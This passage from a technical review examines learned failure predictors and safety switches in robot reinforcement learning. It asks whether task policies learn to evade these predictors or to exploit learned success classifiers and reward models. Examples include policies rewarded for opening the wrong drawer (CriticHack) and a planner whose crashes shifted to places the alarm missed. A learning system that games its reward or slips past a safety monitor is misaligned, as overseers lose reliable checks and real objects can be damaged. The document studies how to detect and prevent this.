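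Only Ha and colleagues count human resets. The three other entries for human or collection time cover data prepared before the predictor ran. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the predictor saved labour on most of these robots, which was one of the main reasons for building it. Someone has to restore a spilled bag or a collapsed Jenga tower, but someone also has to reset the scene after a successful run if the next run must start from the same place.

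### Separating the predictor from everything else

An experiment could isolate the predictor's contribution by keeping the robot, the fallback, the resets and the force limits the same and changing only what triggers the fallback. One group of runs would never use the fallback. The others would trigger it at random, by a hand-set rule or by the learned predictor, each adjusted to intervene equally often.

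The random trigger is the least familiar of these and the most informative. Any switch reduces the time that the task policy is in control, and with it the opportunities for failure. If violations occur in proportion to that time and the fallback causes none, a random trigger with an intervention share s leaves

violations with random trigger = (1 − s) · violations without a switch

The critic that Yang and colleagues tested on the A1 intervened in 75.6 per cent of steps. By this formula, a random trigger that intervened as often would prevent about three quarters of the falls without predicting anything. In Seo and colleagues' simulated block-pulling task, the original filter intervened in 7 per cent of steps and cut the reinforcement-learning policy's failures by 27 per cent. UNISafe intervened in 38 per cent of steps and cut failures by 51 per cent. Both prevented more failures than the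 formula predicts for random interventions, and the original filter had the larger margin per step it took over.

The formula gives only a first estimate, because an interruption also changes what happens next. When researchers replay a recorded sequence of commands, a single pause or detour may shift the gripper so that it misses the tower for the rest of the sequence. A random trigger might therefore prevent many more collapses than the share of steps in which it intervenes would suggest. UNISafe's hardware result, in which the tower fell in 8 per cent of replays, would be more convincing if compared with a random trigger that took over in the same 19 per cent of steps.

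Interventions also differ in length. One takeover lasting two seconds and twenty lasting a tenth of a second each take up the same share of time but have very different effects. The simplest way to control for this is to record when the learned trigger took over in one session and replay those times in another, where they are unrelated to the danger. This would cause real accidents, so it suits robots that can withstand them, such as the Minitaur or the Berkeley Humanoid.

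Several studies ran parts of this experiment:

- Yang and colleagues compared a hand-set trigger with a learned one on the A1, but for only ten trajectories and with very different intervention shares.
- Shithil and Liu put three learned triggers in front of the same recovery policy on a Franka arm. They had no hand-set trigger, and did not match the intervention shares.
- He and colleagues ran the same task policy on the Go1 with the switch on and off, as Nakamura and colleagues did on the Franka. This measures the trigger and the fallback together.
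- Li and colleagues replaced the trigger and the recovery policy one at a time, but only in simulation.

*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested a fallback with nearly perfect timing. The researchers switched to the falling policy at the moment they pushed the robot, so any remaining damage was due to that policy. None of the studies in the table reports a hardware run with a random trigger.

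## Violations as policies improve, and whether policies learn to evade the predictor

A comparison with a random trigger measures what a predictor contributes at one point in training. But the task policy keeps changing, and a predictor that was accurate at the start may later miss a much larger share of failures. The violation count can fall even as the predictor gets worse, because a better policy gets into danger less often.

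### How violations can fall while the predictor gets worse

Call a situation dangerous if it would end in a violation with the task policy left in control. Let D be the average number of dangerous situations per episode, m the share of them in which the predictor raises no alarm, and f the share of rescues that fail. The number of violations per episode is then

V = D · [m + (1 − m) · f]

The first term in the brackets covers missed alarms and the second covers failed rescues. (The formula leaves out violations that the recovery behaviour causes after a false alarm.) Here is an invented example with an early and a late stage of training:

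| Per episode | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations, D | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Missed-alarm rate, m | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Failed-rescue rate, f | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Missed alarms, D · m | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Failed rescues, D · (1 − m) · f | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| Violations, V | 0.112 | 0.060 |

Violations nearly halve even though the missed-alarm rate rises fivefold. Justified interventions also drop, from 36 to 5 per 100 episodes, so a falling intervention share like the A1's would look like progress too. The damage to the predictor would show only in a harder scene. If D went back to 0.40 while m stayed at 0.50, the robot would have 0.24 violations per episode, more than twice the starting rate.

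### When better policies cause more violations

A rising violation count is equally ambiguous, because a policy that attempts more can also get into more danger. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulated household tasks, such as taking a dish from a crowded table without knocking anything over. They fine-tuned robot models on safe demonstrations using imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded actions, rather than reinforcement learning, and they used no failure predictor.

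| Model (simulation) | Runs with a violation, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.3% | 17.5% |
| π0 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA | 16.8% | 37.3% |

Peng and colleagues split each violation rate into how often the robot touched a task object and how often it then caused a violation. After fine-tuning, the second factor fell for all three models. π0.5 had touched an object in 41 per cent of runs and caused a violation in 54 per cent of those; afterwards the figures were 84 and 21 per cent. The other two models touched objects in so many more runs that their total violations still rose.

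The team also ran three fine-tuned models on a physical Franka arm, in four settings matched to simulated ones, with 30 runs per model in each setting. Across the 12 model-setting pairs, success rates in simulation and on the robot were closely correlated (0.91), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). This difference may be partly due to scoring, since a person judged the physical runs and software judged the simulated ones. Even so, a simulated trend in violations is weak evidence about the trend on hardware.

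*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) followed a policy through training, testing several saved versions, or checkpoints, on a real robot arm playing air hockey. The policy was Octo, a general-purpose policy fine-tuned by imitation. Without a guard, violations became more severe with further fine-tuning, although the demonstrations were safe. The paper reports the largest violation in each trajectory, which does not show whether violations also became more frequent.

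With a safety layer, the same checkpoints respected the limits throughout, and their success rate rose steadily. Engineers write the limits, such as keeping the arm off the table, as equations, and the layer uses a model of the arm's motion to convert each proposed action into one that obeys them. Because the layer contains no learned predictor, the experiment provides no evidence about missed alarms, but it shows that a robot without the layer can become less safe when it is trained for longer to imitate safe behaviour.

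### Three explanations for a missed alarm

Some missed alarms are ordinary errors, which any trained model makes even on familiar data. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) reports error rates for a related problem, recognising whether a robot has folded a sock. A hand-written detector had false-positive and false-negative rates of about 20 per cent. A classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and roughly 700 hand-labelled attempts still had a validation error of about 15 per cent.

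Some prediction errors happen because the robot has reached a situation that the training data do not cover. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, deliberately produced such errors with a simulated quadcopter. They used 25 recorded failures to calibrate an alarm to miss 5 per cent of collisions. When all the failures came from one half of the room, the miss rate rose as more flights started in the other half, but it stayed near 5 per cent when a quarter of the failures came from that other half.

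The third explanation is exploitation, where training rewards behaviour that the predictor misses. This is hard to distinguish from unfamiliarity, because a policy that exploits the predictor's errors usually does so in situations where the predictor had little training data.

A policy is exploiting the predictor only if D · m, the number of missed alarms per episode, rises. A rise in m alone does not prove exploitation. Suppose the policy in the example learns to avoid all 36 dangerous situations per 100 episodes that the predictor flags, but still runs into the four that the predictor misses. The missed-alarm rate m is now 100 per cent, but there are still four missed alarms per 100 episodes, and violations have fallen to 0.04 per episode.

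To measure either number, researchers can save the task policy at intervals and run each checkpoint with the predictor recording alarms but not intervening. Every dangerous situation then ends in a violation, and m is the share of violations that no timely alarm preceded. Researchers can also count false alarms in the same runs. These violations cause real damage, and telling a miss rate of 10 per cent from one of 50 per cent takes about 20 of them per checkpoint, or 200 episodes when D is 0.10.

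A second predictor can help identify the cause. It is trained on the same data from a different random starting point and is not used to train the policy. Both predictors stay frozen and score the same episodes.

| Explanation | Missed alarms per episode, predictor used in training | Missed alarms per episode, predictor kept aside |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Level or falling | Level or falling |
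| Unfamiliar situations | Rising | Rising about as much |
| Exploitation | Rising | Rising less |

Two predictors trained on the same data may share some errors, so an equal rise in their missed alarms would not rule out exploitation. To rule it out, researchers would also need to score a policy trained without the switch. Repeating the test with a predictor that learns during the run would show whether new data correct the errors. If its missed alarms also rise, the policy is reaching new errors faster than the updates correct the old ones.

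The guarded hardware studies described so far report violation totals, intervention shares or a single accuracy test, which are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. On the da Vinci, every violation was a missed alarm, so V = D · m, but the published totals do not show how D or m changed.

### A planner that steered around the alarm

The closest measurement of errors shifting to cases a predictor misses comes from Feldman and colleagues' simulated quadcopter, although nothing in the simulation learns by trial and error. A planner flew the quadcopter towards a goal past four obstacles it had no information about, and the quadcopter crashed in 52 per cent of flights.

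Their alarm compares the current state with 25 recorded failures and a set of safe recordings. The score is the squared distance to the nearest failure minus the squared distance to the nearest safe state, so a low score means danger. To set the threshold, the researchers score each recorded failure against the other 24, sort the results and take the one at position

k = (N + 1) · (1 − ε), rounded up

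where N is the number of failures and ε the miss rate they will accept. With N = 25 and ε = 0.1, k is 24. A new failure of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking, so at least 24 times in 26, on average, the alarm catches it. This is conformal prediction, the method that UNISafe uses to limit false alarms, applied here to missed ones.

If the alarm misses at most 10 per cent of failures, and 52 per cent of flights fail, at most about 5 per cent of flights should crash without an alarm. Feldman and colleagues then made the planner treat the alarm region as an obstacle. Crashes fell only to 32 per cent of flights and now clustered at the corners of the real obstacles. The planner almost never entered the alarm region, so nearly all of these crashes happened without an alarm. This was about six times the rate the calibration allowed for, because the guarantee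 covers only the original planner's failures.

The researchers also tried a safety critic with a recovery behaviour, as in Recovery RL. With this method, 50 per cent of flights ended in a crash, hardly fewer than with no protection, even though the predicted risk stayed low. They conjecture that the recovery behaviour, which searches for actions with a low risk score, found actions unlike any in the data, for which the score was wrong. Latent safety filters can make a similar error when they predict an escape.

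This was a harsh test for the critic, which had 25 failures to learn from, where Recovery RL normally has hundreds, and could not update during the flights. The result confirms that searching for a low risk score can find places where the score is wrong. But the recovery behaviour did the searching, so the result does not show a task policy learning to evade the critic.

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) reports an "adversarial phenomenon" in a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles. When an obstacle stands between the robot and its target, the task policy drives the robot forward until the critic's alarm goes off, and the recovery policy drives it back until the alarm stops. The robot wastes time moving back and forth at the edge of the alarm region, but it does not evade the critic, as the word "adversarial" might suggest.

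Their other results are mild evidence against exploitation. They froze the critic before task training and later tested the finished policies with the switch turned off, so the tests measured all the danger each policy got into. The policy trained with the switch had a safety cost (the number of time steps spent in unsafe states) of 8.0, compared with 15.84 for the policy trained without it. Training with the switch and a frozen critic therefore made the policy itself safer, but the total cost does not show how much of the remaining danger the critic would have missed.

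### Success detectors that policies learned to exploit

Evidence from physical robots comes from a related problem, where classifiers detect success rather than predict failure. Many robots that learn from camera images use a classifier to judge whether the task is done, and the policy earns reward whenever the classifier reports success. Luo and colleagues explain in *SERL* that reinforcement learning may then find states that the classifier wrongly reports as successes. One remedy is to add all the states the policy visits to the classifier's training set as examples of failure, and to retrain the classifier after each round.

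Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, tested this remedy on a physical Sawyer arm. They also tested a second remedy, in which the robot periodically showed a person an image and asked whether the task was complete, for a total of 25 to 75 questions per training run. The table gives the final success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | With human answers | With visited states as failures | With both |
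|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Placing a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Singh and colleagues attribute the zero success rates to the policy exploiting the classifier. This is plausible because correcting the classifier fixed the problem, but the final success rate does not show what the robot did when it failed. In their simulated door-opening task, training with a correct reward given only on success failed almost as often as training with a classifier that was never updated. Some of the zeros on the real arm could therefore mean that the reward gave too little guidance, whether or not the policy exploited it.

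More recent systems use large general-purpose reward models that score a video of the robot against a written instruction. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a physical arm with one such model, RoboReward, which also decided when an episode had succeeded. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, so the episode ended early and training reinforced the mistake. Success still rose from 20 to 55 per cent in a one-stage task, but it stayed at 20 per cent in a two-stage task. With their own reward model, Robometer, success reached 85 per cent in the one-stage task and 70 per cent in the two-stage task.

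In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SERL, found that Robometer has a similar weakness. They trained a policy in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers, with Robometer's score as the reward. As a control, they repeated the training but based the reward on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open. They then tested the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per row.

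| Policy on the physical arm | Opened the middle drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on a corrected Robometer score | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on the learned score nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures, while training on the true outcome barely changed them, so the reward model caused the increase. The success rate improved in both cases and would not have revealed the problem on its own.

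The reward model also looked accurate. Robometer scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time when the failure involves the wrong drawer. Most failures in the test achieved little and were easy to recognise, so the overall figure obscured this weakness. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that more accurate reward models lead to better-performing policies in three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. This is compatible with the CriticHack result, because success rose there along with the unwanted behaviour.

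Luo and colleagues derive a rule for which behaviours will spread. For a small amount of training that also penalises departures from the original policy, a behaviour c becomes more common if

average reward of c > average reward of the behaviours it can replace

Before training, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored above the overall average, so both became more common, while attempts that achieved nothing became less common. The rule gave the right prediction in all nine simulated training studies, including seven in which the prediction was made beforehand. Applying it takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 episodes for one training run.

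### Whether a failure predictor is exploitable in the same way

The rule also helps with failure predictors. A success classifier rewards the policy for each false positive, but the policy gets no reward for a missed alarm when the predictor is used as a switch. The missed behaviour becomes more common only if it earns more reward than the alternatives after its violations are counted.

Suppose a robot can carry a cup close past a vase or take a longer way round. The close pass earns 1 if the vase stays up and 0 if it falls, and the policy's other behaviour earns 0.7 on average. If the vase falls in one close pass out of ten, close passes earn 0.9 on average, so when the predictor misses them, training makes them more common and more vases break. If the vase falls half the time, close passes earn 0.5 on average, and training discourages them even without the predictor. A switch is therefore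 most open to exploitation where the missed behaviour earns above-average reward and is only moderately risky, or where a violation reduces reward only slightly. A penalty is more like the success classifier, because every underestimate of risk directly increases the policy's reward.

The main evidence that exploitation has occurred on physical robots is CriticHack, which has a control and directly counts the unwanted behaviour. The Sawyer and RoboReward results show that learning on the hardware itself can run into the same problem. All three concern learned models of success, but learned models of danger are probably vulnerable too, since they are often smaller networks trained on a few hundred failures.

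Exploitation of a learned reward has appeared on a physical robot, but exploitation of a learned failure predictor is still inferred from related cases. The real arm in CriticHack showed an exploit that its policies had learned in simulation. On the da Vinci, a collision ended the episode, so the policy had reason to avoid the collisions the predictor missed as well as those it flagged. Guarded hardware runs have also been short, with 50 episodes for FARL and three hours for SEVI, which leaves little time to find a predictor's weak points. Ordinary error and limited data are enough to explain the missed alarms in those studies.

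### Updating the predictor during training

The most direct remedy is to keep training the predictor on the current policy's behavior, as Recovery RL did on the da Vinci. But the predictor needs to learn from its missed alarms, and these are infrequent. In the late stage of the invented example, only one occurs every 20 episodes.

The methods that repaired success classifiers do not transfer easily to failure predictors. Labelling every visited state as unsuccessful works for success classifiers because a robot that is still learning rarely succeeds. Doing the same for a failure predictor would mean labelling every visited state as dangerous, although most are safe, and the predictor would soon raise an alarm in every state.

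Human labels are also hard to use for correcting a failure predictor. Singh and colleagues asked people to label the states with the highest predicted success, since only those can be false positives, and there are few of them. Missed alarms occur in states with low predicted risk, which make up most of a normal run, so a person would have to label many safe states to find one error. Engineers can instead look for errors before training, as Luo and colleagues did for some HIL-SERL tasks by recording extra examples of false positives and false negatives for the success classifier.

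Updating the predictor also loses some of the benefit of testing it in advance, because a miss rate measured for one version of the predictor and one policy does not apply to the next version and policy. Feldman and colleagues list recalibrating for new policies without collecting new data as future work.

### Penalising interventions

Yang and colleagues set the A1's trigger by hand, so the policy could avoid their penalty for interventions only by keeping its measured tilt, height and speeds within the limits. With a learned trigger, a policy can also avoid the penalty by moving to dangerous states that the predictor rates as safe. The quadcopter planner moved to such states when it had to avoid the alarm region.

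Wang and colleagues used a bonus instead of a penalty:

bonus = α · g(risk) · (a_task · a_rec)

Here g rises from 0 to 1 with the critic's risk score, α sets the size of the bonus, and the last term is positive when the proposed action points the same way as the recovery action and negative when it points the opposite way. With the switch turned off after training, two versions of the bonus cut the safety cost from 8.0 to 4.3 and 5.8, with slightly less task reward. This is encouraging because the cost came from the simulator's record of unsafe states, not the critic. The bonus alone protected the robot less well during training, so it cannot replace the switch.

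The robot can earn the bonus only in states where the predicted risk is high, so a large α could reward it for returning to those states. The researchers' proof covers only a single step and does not rule this out. Results during training were mixed. One version of the bonus had a lower ratio of maximum reward to maximum cost than the plain switch (1.05 against 1.23), and the other had a higher one (1.42). Both versions had a slightly higher ratio of average reward to average cost than the plain switch (2.68 and 2.67 against 2.56).

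### Uncertainty thresholds and independent fallbacks

An uncertainty threshold like SEVI's is meant to catch unfamiliar situations. It helps against exploitation only if the predictor's uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong. Singh and colleagues' experience with a success classifier suggests that this is often not the case. Asking people about the states the classifier scored highest worked well, but asking about those with the most uncertain scores did not, so the errors that mattered for the policy were the confident ones. Training a policy behind an uncertainty threshold could also favor confident errors, since uncertain ones trigger the switch.

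Changing the fallback may help more than adding a second threshold. The best of Feldman and colleagues' quadcopter controllers left the original planner alone until its planned path entered the alarm region, then steered towards the nearest recorded safe flight. The planner did not try to avoid alarms, so the calibration stayed valid until the switch. The fallback also did not depend on finding a low risk score. The controller crashed in 14 per cent of 50 simulated flights, compared with 50 per cent for the critic and its recovery behaviour. In 30 flights on a real quadcopter, starting from a planner that already avoided some obstacles, the danger score occasionally crossed its limit, which it had not done in simulation. A task policy that keeps learning would need new safe recordings as it reaches new places, since the fallback works only if a recorded safe flight is close enough to reach.
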